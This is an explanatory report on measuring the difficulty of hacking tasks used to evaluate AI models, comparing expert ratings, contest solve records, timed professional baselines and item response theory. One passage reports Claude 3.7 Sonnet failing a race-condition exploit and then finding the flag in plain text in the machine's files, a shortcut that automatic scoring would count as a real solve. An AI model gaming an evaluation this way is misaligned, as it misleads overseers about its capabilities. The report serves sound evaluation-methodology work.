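Anthropic says it uses SOLVE, which Irregular describes as an open standard. In its February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic matched the difficulty bands to human working times: under 3 hours for easy tasks, 3 to 5 hours for medium ones and well over 5 hours for hard ones. It based these times on consultation with experts and data on people doing the tasks.

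Later that year, in the card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic kept the score ranges but changed the times. Easy now meant under 1.5 hours, medium meant 1.5 to 4 hours, and hard meant well over 4 hours, so a two-hour task that was easy in February was medium a few months later. Anthropic called the new times very rough and said they were for one person working alone, not a team of experienced competitors. They are best read as a loose description of the bands, since SOLVE contains no question about time.

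In its 2025 tests, Anthropic also sorted reverse engineering tasks and attacks on networks into easy, medium and hard bands, though the published version of SOLVE doesn't cover them. The cards don't explain how Anthropic scored these tasks.

Anthropic also used the difficulty labels to decide which tests to run on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It planned to run tasks rated 7.0 or higher only if the model could solve medium tasks in at least three categories, including networks and binary exploitation, or if its experts judged that the model would give unskilled attackers significantly more help. The model solved 13 of 23 easy tasks and 4 of 13 medium ones, and Anthropic skipped the hardest tasks.

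### The case for asking an expert

The best argument for rating is that it works for tasks nobody has attempted yet. AISI commissioned private tasks before it adapted any public ones. Ghanem explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025) that the institute thought it understood the risks it wanted to study better than the organisers of a hacking contest would.

The drawback of private tasks is that they lack records of hundreds of people trying to solve them. AISI has been recruiting people to attempt its own tasks, but this takes time, and a new model may be available for testing for only a short period before its release. Until people have attempted a task, its difficulty label can only come from an expert's judgement.

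Experts can also rate a task again after it changes. US AISI and UK AISI report that the British institute cut down the instructions for some of the CSAW tasks so that they gave as little help as the instructions for its own tasks, which are often a single sentence and a question. A task may be harder without the original instructions, in which case the contest's records describe an easier version. SOLVE explicitly includes hints and access to the code among the factors an evaluator considers.

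Separate ratings for each component of a task also show where experts think the difficulty lies. A first solve time of two hours doesn't show whether the team spent them reading code or writing an exploit. If a model keeps failing tasks with high scores for code analysis but solves those with high scores for exploit development, its developer can see that it is probably weaker at code analysis, which a single success rate wouldn't show.

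Irregular compared SOLVE scores with results from a contest and found a good but imperfect match, which is some evidence that structured ratings track real difficulty.

### Knowing the answer

These methods depend on raters who know the solution. Irregular requires "intimate familiarity" with the flaws and the intended way to exploit them. In AISI's procedure, the person who wrote or adapted the task gave the first rating. Such raters have the same problem as contest organisers who label their own tasks, because they already know which odd-looking details matter, and working that out is much of the difficulty. A reviewer who hadn't seen the solution might give a fairer estimate, but would have to solve the task first, and the tester could then simply record how long it took.

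Like an organiser's label, a rating covers only the intended solution. One of the tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet involved a race condition, a flaw that can be exploited only if two events happen in the right order within a very short time. The model tried to exploit it, failed, and then searched the computer's files and found the flag in plain text. Anthropic's staff noticed this when they read the transcript. An automatic count would have recorded a solved race-condition task, at whatever level the raters had given it. Reading transcripts catches such cases, but it takes up some of the expert time that rating was supposed to save.

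### Harder than what?

In practice, evaluators often judge a flaw by comparing it with others they have seen, as Irregular admits. An evaluator who has spent a month on very difficult tasks may give an ordinary one a lower score than a colleague would. AISI had less of this problem within its own set of tasks because one in-house researcher applied the same standard to all of them. But if that standard was too strict for cryptography, it would have affected every cryptography task, and the ratings would still look consistent.

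Comparison also works badly at the top of a scale, where there are few tasks to compare. AISI's reviewers had only two tasks at level 4, so they had almost no examples of what separates an expert task from a practitioner one.

SOLVE+ deals with part of this by describing what each score means. For the range of places an attacker has to search, a 1 is a single scan of a known address, a 5 involves several environments, and a 10 is a target that actively resists analysis. Irregular also has a colleague check the scores before it uses a new scenario. Evaluators can still disagree about whether a task is a 5 or a 6, and how often they do has to be measured.

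Formulas can also introduce errors. Irregular found that its score for code readability, which covers the work needed to undo deliberate scrambling, had too little effect on the code analysis score. An evaluator could answer every question correctly and still get a total that was too low.

### Years on the job

Another weakness of AISI's levels is that years of experience are a rough measure of skill. Its 2024 definitions count years of professional work in cybersecurity as a whole, but the reviewers gave each task a separate level in each domain. Someone who has monitored a company's network for eight years is a practitioner by those definitions, but may never have written an exploit and could find a level 2 exploitation task impossible.

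If AISI had defined the levels by years of work in one domain, few people would fit them neatly, since most security jobs mix several. The boundaries are also partly a matter of choice. AISI previously put apprentices at one to three years of experience, but later defined apprentice tasks as needing less than a year.

Some of the most skilled players have no professional experience. If only years of work counted, a student who has entered hacking contests every weekend since age fifteen would rank below apprentice level, but might still break out of the chroot jail in an evening.

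## What do records of human solves measure?

A solve record shows that someone completed a task and how long it took, without anyone having to judge what skill the task requires. For example, a log could show that a student with no professional experience broke out of AISI's chroot jail in an evening. Testers use several kinds of solve record, and each reflects different people, such as the fastest team in a contest or a few paid professionals. The same task can take ten minutes in one record and three hours in another, and both can be correct.

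### The share of teams that solved a task

Contest software logs every correct flag, so counting the teams that solved a task takes no extra work. The count covers everyone who entered the contest. To calculate the share of teams that solved the task, a tester has to decide which teams attempted it.

A task's solve rate depends on which teams are counted. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, report that 8,129 human teams registered for the 2025 edition of Cyber Apocalypse, but only 3,994 solved at least one task. A task with 400 solves would have a solve rate of about 5% among registered teams and 10% among teams that solved anything. The choice of teams also affects how good a model looks. In the track that Petrov and Volkov's organisation, Palisade Research, ran for AI agents, the best agent solved 20 of the 62 tasks. That put it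 in the top 10% of registered teams but only the top 21% of teams with at least one solve.

Neither total is quite right for a single task, because some teams never opened it. They may have run out of time or had nobody who knew any cryptography. Even an easy task gets few solves if few teams open it. The best total is the number of people who tried the task. *AIRTBench* uses this number, but many public scoreboards show only the successes.

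### First solve time and the size of the field

First solve time is the fastest team's time. It tends to be shorter when more teams enter, because there are more chances that one of them is exceptionally fast.

Suppose that a team picked at random takes a median of 60 minutes to solve a task, and that the times follow a lognormal distribution with a log standard deviation of 1. This means that the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, and about two-thirds of teams take between 22 and 163 minutes. If F(t) is the chance that one team finishes within t minutes, and n teams work independently, the chance that none of them has finished by then is

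(1 − F(t))ⁿ

The typical first solve time is when the chance that no team has solved the task falls to one half. For the same task and the same average team ability, this is about 13 minutes with 10 teams, about 5 minutes with 100 and about 2.5 minutes with 1,000.

The first solve time also depends on how much the teams' times vary. The table gives the typical first solve, in minutes, for tasks that all have a median of 60 minutes:

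| Teams | Log standard deviation 0.5 | Log standard deviation 1 | Log standard deviation 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28 | 13 | 6 |
| 100 | 18 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

No real team could finish in half a minute, since reading the task and downloading the files takes longer, but the pattern matters for real tasks too. Times probably vary most on tasks that depend on one obscure fact, because a team that knows it finishes almost at once and the others may search all day. With 1,000 teams and a log standard deviation of 1.5, a task with a median of five hours would typically have a first solve of about 2.5 minutes, the same as the one-hour task in the middle column. First solve time therefore tends to make tasks that need rare knowledge look easier than they are for most people.

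Comparing tasks within one contest removes most of the effect that the number of teams has on first solve times, but not the effect of how widely the teams' times vary. To correct for the number of teams when comparing tasks from different contests, a tester would need to know how widely the times varied, and the first solve time alone doesn't show that.

### Racing, sleeping and sharing the work

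A solve time measured from the start of a contest includes any time before the team began the task. Teams choose the order in which they attempt tasks, and may leave one that looks unpleasant for hours. If a lone player solves three one-hour tasks in a row, the recorded times are one, two and three hours. In a large field, some other team probably started with the third task, so the first solve time is less inflated by this delay than an ordinary team's time.

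Contests can last for days, so long solve times may include sleep. For example, probably no one worked on robust-cbc, the 25-hour task in *Cybench*, without a break.

Sharing the work has the opposite effect. The 18,369 players at Cyber Apocalypse 2025 formed 8,129 teams, an average of just over two players each, though some teams are much larger. In the invented task with a flag in forty pieces, one person needs 400 minutes to find every piece, while a team of five could split the search and finish in 80. The team wouldn't save time this way on the task with the obscure cipher flaw, because four extra people who don't know about the flaw are little help.

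First solves also come from people who are racing. Hack The Box's *Introduction to HTB Labs*, a guide to the company's practice platform, explains that the first solve, or "first blood", earns more points than later ones and puts the winner's name on the task's page. This is partly an advantage, because the time comes from somebody who was trying hard to be quick rather than learning the subject as they went. In another contest Petrov and Volkov ran, human teams matched the speed of AI agents, and players said they already knew the standard techniques for such tasks. One had years of experience on internationally ranked teams.

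### How *Cybench* got its times

Few contests publish first solve times in a convenient form. An appendix to *Cybench* describes how Zhang and colleagues reconstructed the times for their 40 tasks.

| Contest | Tasks | Source of the solve time | Start of the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Apocalypse 2024 | 17 | Fastest of the eight teams that solved every task | Start of the contest |
| SekaiCTF 2022 and 2023 | 12 | Automatic announcements on a chat server | Release of the task |
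| GlacierCTF 2023 | 9 | Automatic announcements on a chat server | Start of the contest, when all tasks came out |
| HKCERT CTF | 2 | Organisers' announcements on a chat server | Estimated release of the task |

At Cyber Apocalypse, the true first solve may have been earlier than the recorded one, because the recorded times come only from eight very good all-round teams. A team of cryptographers could have solved a cryptography task in ten minutes, but its time wouldn't count if it then failed at everything else. The formula for field size also doesn't apply directly to these times, because the eight teams are far from a random sample.

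The two HKCERT times are rougher. The organisers announced 32 minutes into the contest that ten teams had solved a task called Back to the Past, so Zhang and colleagues recorded 32 minutes, although the first team must have finished somewhat earlier. For MOTP, the website with a leaked password, the announcement came after 4 hours and 52 minutes. The organisers had released a second wave of tasks at the four-hour mark without listing them. Zhang and colleagues assumed that MOTP was in that wave because the organisers had labelled it "easy", and they recorded 52 minutes. This time therefore depends partly on an organiser's label, although solve times are supposed to be independent of such labels. If MOTP had been available from the start, its time would be 292 minutes.

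The recorded times are much more reliable for the 21 tasks with automatic announcements than for the other 19, where each time is an upper limit or an estimate. These less reliable times are good enough to tell a five-minute task from a five-hour one, but too imprecise for a tier boundary at, say, 45 minutes.

### The median time at Hack The Box

According to Petrov and Volkov, Hack The Box uses a different measure for its own difficulty estimates, the median time participants take to solve a task. This time runs from when a participant first downloads the task's files or starts the machine to attack until they submit the flag.

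A median doesn't systematically fall as the field grows. In the lognormal example, it would be about 60 minutes with 10, 100 or 1,000 teams, though the figure would be less precise with a small field. Starting the clock when a participant opens the task excludes the hours a team spent on other tasks beforehand, but not the hours it spends on them afterwards. If a team downloads all the files in the first five minutes to look through them, the clock for every task starts then.

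The median solving time describes a typical solver, who may be very different from a typical entrant. People who open a task and give up have no solving time, so they don't raise the median. Suppose that 2,000 of 4,000 teams solve an easy task in a median of 40 minutes, and only 20 solve a hard one, in a median of two hours. Those 20 probably include some of the best teams in the contest. The hard task's median is only three times as long, but most of the teams that solved the easy task couldn't have solved the hard one in any reasonable time. Testers who publish the median should therefore publish the solve rate with it.

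### Which teams count as experts

When a contest records times for thousands of teams, a tester can choose whose times to use. Petrov and Volkov examined how much this choice affects a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. They ranked the human teams at Cyber Apocalypse 2025 by leaderboard place and calculated the horizon several times, each time counting a different top percentage of teams as experts.

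The horizon changed with the percentage, though the estimates stayed within a similar order of magnitude. That is precise enough to tell whether models can do tasks that take minutes or days, but difficulty tiers often span less than a factor of ten. Using the times Anthropic gave for its bands later in 2025, a threefold difference in the experts' speed could move a task from easy to hard.

Readers can easily lose track of the reference population, as the paper's main result shows. According to the text, AI can solve tasks that take "a median CTF participant" about an hour, but the caption of the graph it refers to attributes the times to the top 1% of human teams. The difference could be large. In the lognormal example, the median team takes an hour and the team at the fastest 1% mark takes 6 minutes. If the top 1% take an hour, an ordinary participant would take much longer, and the result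 is more impressive than the text suggests.

Leaderboard position is also an imperfect measure of expertise. Teams rank higher by solving more tasks, so an expert who attempts only cryptography ranks below a large team of generalists. Faster teams also win ties, so a tester who uses the ranking to choose which teams' solving times to count is selecting partly on those same times.

### Timing recruited experts

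METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems work on their own, has published the most detailed account of how to record timed baselines. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 97 tasks from HCAST, a METR collection covering cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and general reasoning.

METR recruits professionals who have, on average, about five years of experience in the relevant field. They work in the same computing environment as the AI agents, and METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating. They earn bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If three people take 30, 60 and 240 minutes, the geometric mean is about 76 minutes, while the ordinary average is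 110. The geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow run, and Kwa and colleagues found that it predicted models' performance better.

When nobody has completed a task under these conditions, METR estimates the time from looser trial runs and from similar tasks. It did this for 21 of the 97 HCAST tasks.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that METR updates as it tests new models, also requires a task to be a coherent piece of work that people can't easily split up. METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and the same applies to searching an enormous text for a few hidden items. The forty-piece flag would therefore not count as a seven-hour task.

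Human baselines are scarcest for the longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but only 5 of the 31 have measured human times, compared with 6 in the earlier set. AISI's partly timed narrow suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, with few human baselines for them. The top of a time-based scale can therefore depend mostly on expert judgement, even when the tester describes the scale as measuring human working times.

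### How far estimates differ from measured times

Kwa and colleagues at METR compared estimated and measured times for six software repairs from a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified. Annotators had sorted the benchmark's repairs into four bands by how long they expected each to take. The four repairs expected to take under 15 minutes took people 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The two in the one-to-four-hour band each took between two and three hours.

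Three of the four short estimates were thus too low, at least one of them by a factor of five or more, while both of the longer ones were right. Some of the gap may not be error, because the annotators were imagining an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, and METR's workers hadn't had that time. Six tasks are also far too few to establish a rule, and none involved hacking. Professionals have also estimated times for contest tasks, which allows a closer comparison.

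Familiarity can greatly reduce solve time. In another experiment, Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors real problems from METR's own code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Both are professionals, so "expert time" is ambiguous unless the tester states what the expert already knows. The same could apply in hacking, where one expert may have attacked a particular product for years and another may be seeing it for the first time.

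Very short solve times can also be a misleading measure of technical difficulty. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A ten-minute task may contain only three minutes of technical work, so differences in solve time between the easiest tasks can come from the length of their instructions.

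### What happens to failed attempts

Like the Hack The Box median, METR's rule leaves out people who failed. The HCAST times come from 286 successful runs out of about 460 attempts. Leaving out failures makes little difference on a task that nearly everyone finishes, but on the long tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

The next table shows how large the bias can get if people's times are lognormal with a log standard deviation of 1, everyone stops after eight hours, and the tester takes the geometric mean of the successful times.

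| True median time | Share who finish within 8 hours | Recorded time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 98% | 57 minutes |
| 8 hours | 50% | 3.6 hours |
| 24 hours | 14% | 4.8 hours |

Only people who finished within the eight-hour limit have a recorded time, so no recorded time can exceed eight hours, however hard the task is. The 24-hour task should take three times as long as the 8-hour one, but the recorded times make it only a third longer. This bias makes the top tiers look closer in difficulty than they are.

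METR adopted its rule because some people failed for lack of the right expertise and others gave up for no clear reason. The payment scheme also encouraged people to guess or quit early and move on to a task that would earn them more. Kwa and colleagues show the size of this effect by calculating a time horizon for the humans. Because METR paid people for up to eight hours per task, a horizon of about eight hours would have been reasonable, but the result was 1.5 hours, which they consider artificially low.

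Testers can use survival analysis to include failed attempts without treating them all as proof of difficulty. Medical researchers use this method when a trial ends before every patient has recovered. It would record an unsuccessful eight-hour attempt as "more than eight hours", while an attempt abandoned after 20 minutes would count only as "more than 20 minutes". The method works well if people stop for reasons unrelated to their progress, such as reaching the time limit, but less well if they stop because they can see that they are stuck.

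Leaving out failed attempts makes recorded times too short. However, METR thinks its times are probably longer than an expert's would be, because its workers know less about each task than a professional who does it daily. The two errors may partly cancel out, but the error from leaving out failures grows with task length.

### Putting tasks on one scale

Item response theory, which exam designers use to compare questions, tries to separate the difficulty of a task from the ability of the people who attempted it. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each person or team an ability θ and each task a difficulty β. The chance that the team solves the task is then

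P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A team whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance rises to 88% if the team's ability is 2 points above the difficulty and falls to 12% if it is 2 points below. A computer program estimates the abilities and difficulties by finding the values that best predict the record of which teams solved which tasks, meaning the values that make that record most likely.

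For example, suppose half of a group of beginners, all with ability −1, solve task A, and half of a group of strong players, all with ability 2, solve task B. Both tasks have a 50% solve rate, but A's difficulty is −1 and B's is 2. Under the model, a beginner would solve B only about 5% of the time. If every team had attempted every task, this correction would not change the ranking, because in the Rasch model the task with fewer solves is then always the harder one.

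*Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024) uses the method to label benchmark problems. It calculates their difficulty from human results, with an extra term for the chance of guessing correctly. A hacking benchmark could normally leave that term out, because a long flag is almost impossible to guess.

The estimates need plenty of data. *Difficulty as a Proxy for Measuring Intrinsic Cognitive Load Item* (2025), a study of school questions, dropped questions with fewer than 100 responses, and *Representing Visual Evidence for Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) set the minimum at 200. In the second study, difficulties ran from about −2.9 to 2.0, with an average standard error of 0.06. A large hacking contest has enough teams to meet either minimum, but its hardest tasks may have only a few solves. If all the teams were equally able and 3 out of 4,000 solved a task, the standard error of its difficulty would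 be almost 0.6. A task with no solves has no finite estimate. Three or four timed runs per task are also far too few for this method.

Difficulty scores from separate contests are also hard to compare. *MathDuels* (2026), which applies the Rasch model to AI models solving mathematics problems, points out that the chance of success depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. A tester could add 3 to every ability and every difficulty in a contest without changing any prediction. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and testers usually set it at the average team or task. A task rated 0 at a school contest and one rated 0 at a professional contest could each be a task that the average team there has an even chance of solving, so the ratings don't show which task is harder.

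The tester can use teams that entered both contests to link the two scales. Suppose forty teams did, and their average ability is 1.5 on the school contest's scale and −0.5 on the professional contest's. Because these are the same teams, the tester adds 2 to every ability and difficulty from the professional contest. A professional task with difficulty 0 then has difficulty 2 on the school scale, and the average school team should solve it about 12% of the time.

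Shared tasks would work the same way, but contests seldom reuse tasks because players publish the solutions. A tester could also recruit one group of people to attempt a few tasks from each contest. Without any overlap in teams or tasks, the results alone can't link the scales, however many teams took part. The tester would have to assume, for example, that the teams in the two contests were equally strong.

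Even a well-linked scale uses one number to describe a team's ability. A single number can't adequately describe a team with an excellent cryptographer and nobody who understands websites. Fitting a separate scale for each category would help, but each estimate would then be based on fewer solves.

METR adapted the formula to avoid estimating difficulty from solves. Kwa and colleagues set each task's difficulty to the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it, and fit only the model's ability and how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. This expresses ability as a time horizon in minutes or hours, which readers understand, but any error in the human times carries over into the model's score.

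### The case for records, and their price

AISI acknowledges that other experts could be faster or slower than the ones it timed, but still considers human baselines "a more objective measure of task difficulty than alternative metrics". The best reason to agree is that a solve record can provide evidence against the task author's judgment. If someone solves a supposed eight-hour task in ten minutes, the author has to look for a shortcut, and if ten experts fail, the task may be broken. METR had humans complete every task in its original set at least once to confirm that each could be done from its instructions.

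Records can also improve with more data. A tester who doubts a baseline can time more people, and anyone can recalculate the result with a different rule. METR changed the human time estimates for 26 tasks when it revised its task set in 2026. Experts can also revise their ratings, but another opinion doesn't show what happens when someone attempts the task.

Timed baselines are expensive, though. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 runs, totaling 2,529 hours. At $143.61 an hour, the rate they use for a software engineer when comparing human and model costs, the runs would cost about $363,000, before bonuses or staff time for setup. If half of all attempts fail and each takes eight hours, three successful runs of one task would take 48 hours and cost about $6,900. Tasks that take a working week would cost several times as much, and few experts are free for that long.

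Contest records cost the tester almost nothing and cover far more people than any tester could hire. However, they are becoming harder to interpret because entrants can now use AI. METR throws out runs in which people used forbidden AI tools, which it can detect because it records their screens. An open contest with thousands of remote teams has no comparable check. In the smaller contest that Petrov and Volkov ran in March 2025, four of the seven AI agents solved 19 of the 20 tasks. Those agents competed openly, so the researchers could separate them from the human teams. If a team uses an agent without declaring it, the scoreboard records a human solve. A tester who later uses that record as a human baseline would partly be comparing one model with another.

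## Do the three methods agree on the same tasks?

Few testers have applied more than one method to the same tasks, so the evidence on agreement comes from a handful of small comparisons. In the most complete one, Irregular scored 16 tasks from a 2023 hacking contest using SOLVE, which calculates a score from an expert's answers to set questions. It then compared the scores with the organisers' labels and the contest's results.

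### SOLVE scores and contest results

Several Australian university cybersecurity societies jointly run the contest, DownUnderCTF. In 2023, 2,073 teams registered and 1,424 solved at least one task. Irregular picked 16 tasks that were open from the start, so the first solve times don't include any wait for a task to be released. The tasks covered binary exploitation, reverse engineering, web and cryptography. They ranged widely in difficulty, and one went unsolved.

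Irregular compared the SOLVE scores with three other measures: the organisers' labels, the number of teams that solved each task, and the first solve time. It converted the labels to numbers, from 1 for beginner to 4 for hard. It took the logarithm of the other two measures, so that a step from 10 to 100 teams counts as much as one from 100 to 1,000. For the unsolved task, it entered a first solve time of 48 hours, the length of the contest. It left out the contest's points because they depended only on the number of solves.

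For each comparison, Irregular fitted a straight line and calculated R², which measures how closely the tasks follow that line:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors around the line) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

R² is 1 if every task lies exactly on the line, and 0 if the line predicts the results no better than their average does.

| Measures compared | R² | Range that chance allows with 16 tasks |
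|---|---|---|
| SOLVE score and organisers' labels | 0.79 | 0.49 to 0.92 |
| SOLVE score and number of solving teams | 0.83 | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| SOLVE score and first solve time | 0.72 | 0.37 to 0.90 |
| Number of solving teams and first solve time | 0.88 | 0.68 to 0.96 |

The R² values come from Irregular. The ranges are approximate 95% intervals from Fisher's transformation, a standard way to estimate how far chance could have moved a correlation. Even the low ends of the ranges show some agreement, so the experts' answers are clearly related to how hard the contestants found the tasks. But the ranges overlap too much to show that SOLVE matches the number of solves better than it matches first solve times.

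A predictor of difficulty could in principle beat the R² of 0.88 between the two solve measures, although Irregular uses that figure as a baseline and doesn't expect any predictor to exceed it. If both measures reflect a task's true difficulty equally well and their errors are unrelated, a perfect difficulty score would have an R² of √0.88, or about 0.94, with each of them, because it would have no errors of its own. But the errors are probably related, since a task that most teams put off gets both fewer solves and a later first solve, so the real ceiling is uncertain.

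Irregular names three clear outliers, "pyny", "vrooom vroom" and "0day blog", whose SOLVE scores were much higher or lower than the contest results suggested. It attributes this partly to the limits of its early version of the score. The outliers make up almost one in five of the 16 tasks, which matters to a tester who needs the right tier for a particular task.

### From correlation to tiers

Two measures can have an R² of about 0.8 and still put many tasks in different tiers. The R² of 0.79 between SOLVE scores and organisers' labels corresponds to a correlation of 0.89. If two measures with this correlation both followed bell curves, and a tester cut each into four tiers of equal size, about 63% of tasks would land in the same tier under both. In the two middle tiers, only about half would.

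R² also depends on how varied the tasks are. A set that contains both a beginner's puzzle and a task that 2,000 teams failed to solve will produce a high R² even if the score is poor at separating similar tasks, because those two are easy to tell apart. If the errors around Irregular's line stayed the same but the SOLVE scores were only half as spread out, R² would fall from 0.83 to 0.55. With a third of the spread, it would be 0.35. Testers work within a similarly narrow range when they decide whether a task is medium or hard.

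Irregular also chose the tasks and scored them with its own method. It doesn't report whether its evaluators knew the results when they answered the questions. The organisers publish difficulty labels and regularly publish statistics, so an evaluator judging how complicated a task's flaw was could already have seen that hardly anyone had solved the task. An outside team that scored a new contest's tasks before the contest began would provide much better evidence.

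The agreement with the organisers' labels is weaker support than the agreement with the solves. SOLVE evaluators and task authors both know the intended solution, so both can overlook an easy shortcut and rate the task too hard. Their ratings would then agree, and only the solve record would show the mistake.

Irregular concludes that SOLVE predicts contest results about as well as the authors' labels do, and also shows where a task's difficulty lies. But its article doesn't give an R² for the labels against the number of solves, which is needed for a comparison with SOLVE's 0.83. If the authors' one-word labels did equally well, a tester who only wanted a tier could use them instead of making eleven judgements per task.

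The evidence is also weakest for the hardest tasks. Irregular warns that the statistics are less reliable for tasks that only a few teams solved, yet testers draw some of their most important conclusions from the upper tiers. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that leading models went from nearly zero on hard SOLVE tasks in mid-2025 to about 60% by late autumn. That is a large change on the same set of tasks, whatever their label, but the claim that those tasks require advanced or expert-level skills depends on SOLVE scores in a range where the DownUnderCTF comparison offers little support.

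The comparison also can't test competition level. All 16 tasks come from one contest, so they would all get the same level, which can't explain any differences between them. Testing competition level would require tasks from several contests.

### Single tasks under several labels

The joint test of OpenAI's o1 in 2024 could have provided such a comparison. AISI's part of it included 15 tasks from CSAW, the student contest, each with a competition level, points, contest results and an expert rating. US AISI and UK AISI name three tasks that probably belong to this group: "my first pwnie", "rebug 2" and "trading game". The institutes don't identify these as CSAW tasks, but the names sound like contest entries, unlike the plain names of the tasks they describe as AISI examples, such as Chroot Jail and Man-in-the-Middle.

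The table lists them alongside two *Cybench* tasks, Dynastic (the shifting cipher) and MOTP (the website with a leaked password). A dash means that the sources for a task's other labels don't give that label.

| Task | Competition level | Organiser's label | Expert rating | First solve time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynastic | Professional | Very easy | – | 9 minutes |
| MOTP | Professional | Easy | – | 52 minutes (estimate) |
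| my first pwnie | University (probably) | – | Technical non-expert | – |
| rebug 2 | University (probably) | – | Apprentice | – |
| trading game | University (probably) | – | Practitioner | – |

If the three tasks do come from CSAW, the experts disagreed sharply with the competition level. They placed tasks from a single student contest at three levels, the highest of which corresponds to three to ten years of professional experience. Dynastic comes from a professional contest but is labelled "very easy".

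An organiser's label can differ from a solve record. The organisers called MOTP easy, but its estimated first solve time ranks it 21st among the 40 *Cybench* tasks. If it was available from the start of the contest, it would rank 35th. The label may still have been right for that contest, where first solves were probably slower because it had far fewer teams than Cyber Apocalypse.

No task in the table has all four labels. The report on o1 gives neither points nor solve counts for the CSAW tasks, so readers can't check whether the practitioner task had fewer solves than the apprentice one. Even a perfect match would prove little, because AISI used the contest's results in its ratings. American government specialists also gave opinions on how hard the *Cybench* tasks were during the same project, but the report's list of those tasks includes only first solve times.

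AISI could now run a cleaner test by publishing both the tier and the measured time for each task on which it has timed experts. The test would be fair only if the raters assigned the tiers before seeing the times.

### First solve times and professionals' times

*Cybench* tasks have a second set of human times, used in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), but nearly all of them are the original first solve times. Peters measured the length of hacking tasks that AI models could complete with a 50% success rate and, like METR, needed a human working time for every task. For two other sets, InterCode-CTF and NYU CTF Bench, he estimated the remaining times with help from an AI model, using *Cybench* tasks as reference points.

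A mistake in the *Cybench* times would therefore have spread to the other two sets. Peters had hoped to collect submission times from the contests' websites, but most of the old pages were missing or inaccessible, and the benchmark creators didn't reply.

The best models of mid-2025 had a time horizon of six minutes on this scale, about a tenth of what METR had found for software tasks. Peters suspected that the human times explained much of the gap, since first solve times come from elite teams. When a reader pointed out that these times describe the fastest group instead of a typical expert, Peters agreed that this could have contributed significantly.

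The next version was meant to fix this. In *extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) announced that he and Jack Payne would pay a security expert to estimate working times and would reconcile the estimates with first solve times where they existed. Peters later reported in *3 months career transition into ai safety research software engineering*, the page for one of his grants, that the project led to Lyptus Research, an Australian nonprofit, and to a study with ten security professionals.

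Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, describes the result as a dataset of 291 tasks with time estimates that the ten professionals calibrated, along with transcripts of completed tasks. Lyptus Research's advertisement for the professionals, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, offered tasks matched to each person's skills. The times should therefore describe a specialist in the right field, who would be faster than a security professional picked at random. Matching also means that fewer people work on the same task, so there is less data on how much experts differ.

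*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an online summary of the study, gives the range of times for each set of tasks. These figures are second-hand and so provisional, but the summary's main results match those Clark quotes from Lyptus. The next table compares the ranges with those Peters used in 2025.

| Task set | Competition level | Human times in Peters's 2025 study | Human times in the Lyptus study |
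|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | High school | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | 4.5 to 41 minutes |
| NYU CTF Bench | University | 2 minutes to 6 hours | 35 minutes to 6.8 hours |
| *Cybench* | Professional | 2 minutes to 25 hours | 37 minutes to 6.3 hours |

In the Lyptus figures for *Cybench*, the shortest time is almost 19 times the shortest first solve time, and the longest is about a quarter of the longest first solve time. The longest Lyptus time is therefore only ten times the shortest, compared with about 750 times for first solve times. Both differences fit the known weaknesses of first solve times, which can be too short because they reflect the fastest teams and too long because they can include sleep.

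Part of the change may come from which tasks Lyptus included. Its 291 tasks come from seven sets, while Peters's two sets of short command-line exercises alone had 362, so Lyptus must have left many out. If it dropped the quickest and slowest *Cybench* tasks, the range would have shrunk even if the times had stayed the same. The new times may also not be fully independent of the old ones if Lyptus followed the plan to reconcile the two.

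The ranges also can't show whether professionals' times and first solve times rank the tasks in the same order. If professionals' times were first solve times on a compressed scale, both methods would rank the tasks identically but give different times. Sorting the tasks into thirds by difficulty would then produce the same tiers under either method, but a tier with a fixed boundary in minutes would contain different tasks. For example, 13 of the 40 *Cybench* tasks have a first solve time under half an hour, but none is that short in the Lyptus figures.

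### How far competition levels match professionals' times

The Lyptus ranges also provide a rough test of competition level. The high-school set is clearly easier for professionals than the other two, since its longest task takes 41 minutes and the shortest tasks in the other sets take 35 and 37. But the university and professional sets have almost the same range, and the longest university task takes slightly longer than the longest professional one. Peters also thought many of the university tasks were difficult even for experts.

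Two sets of tasks can have the same shortest and longest solve times and still differ in between. For example, most university tasks might take under an hour and most professional ones over three. The ranges rule out only the idea that every professional task takes longer than every university task. A tester can't infer much about the longest time a task might take an expert from whether it comes from a university or a professional contest.

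Peters's own figures can't be used to check this. In his table, the university and professional sets both start at two minutes, but he estimated the university times using *Cybench* tasks as reference points.

The human times also affect a model's measured time horizon. Peters found that time horizons doubled about every five months. If the best models could do six-minute tasks in spring 2025, they would have reached about 24 minutes ten months later at that rate. Lyptus found horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours for two models from early 2026, GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6, which is about eight times those 24 minutes.

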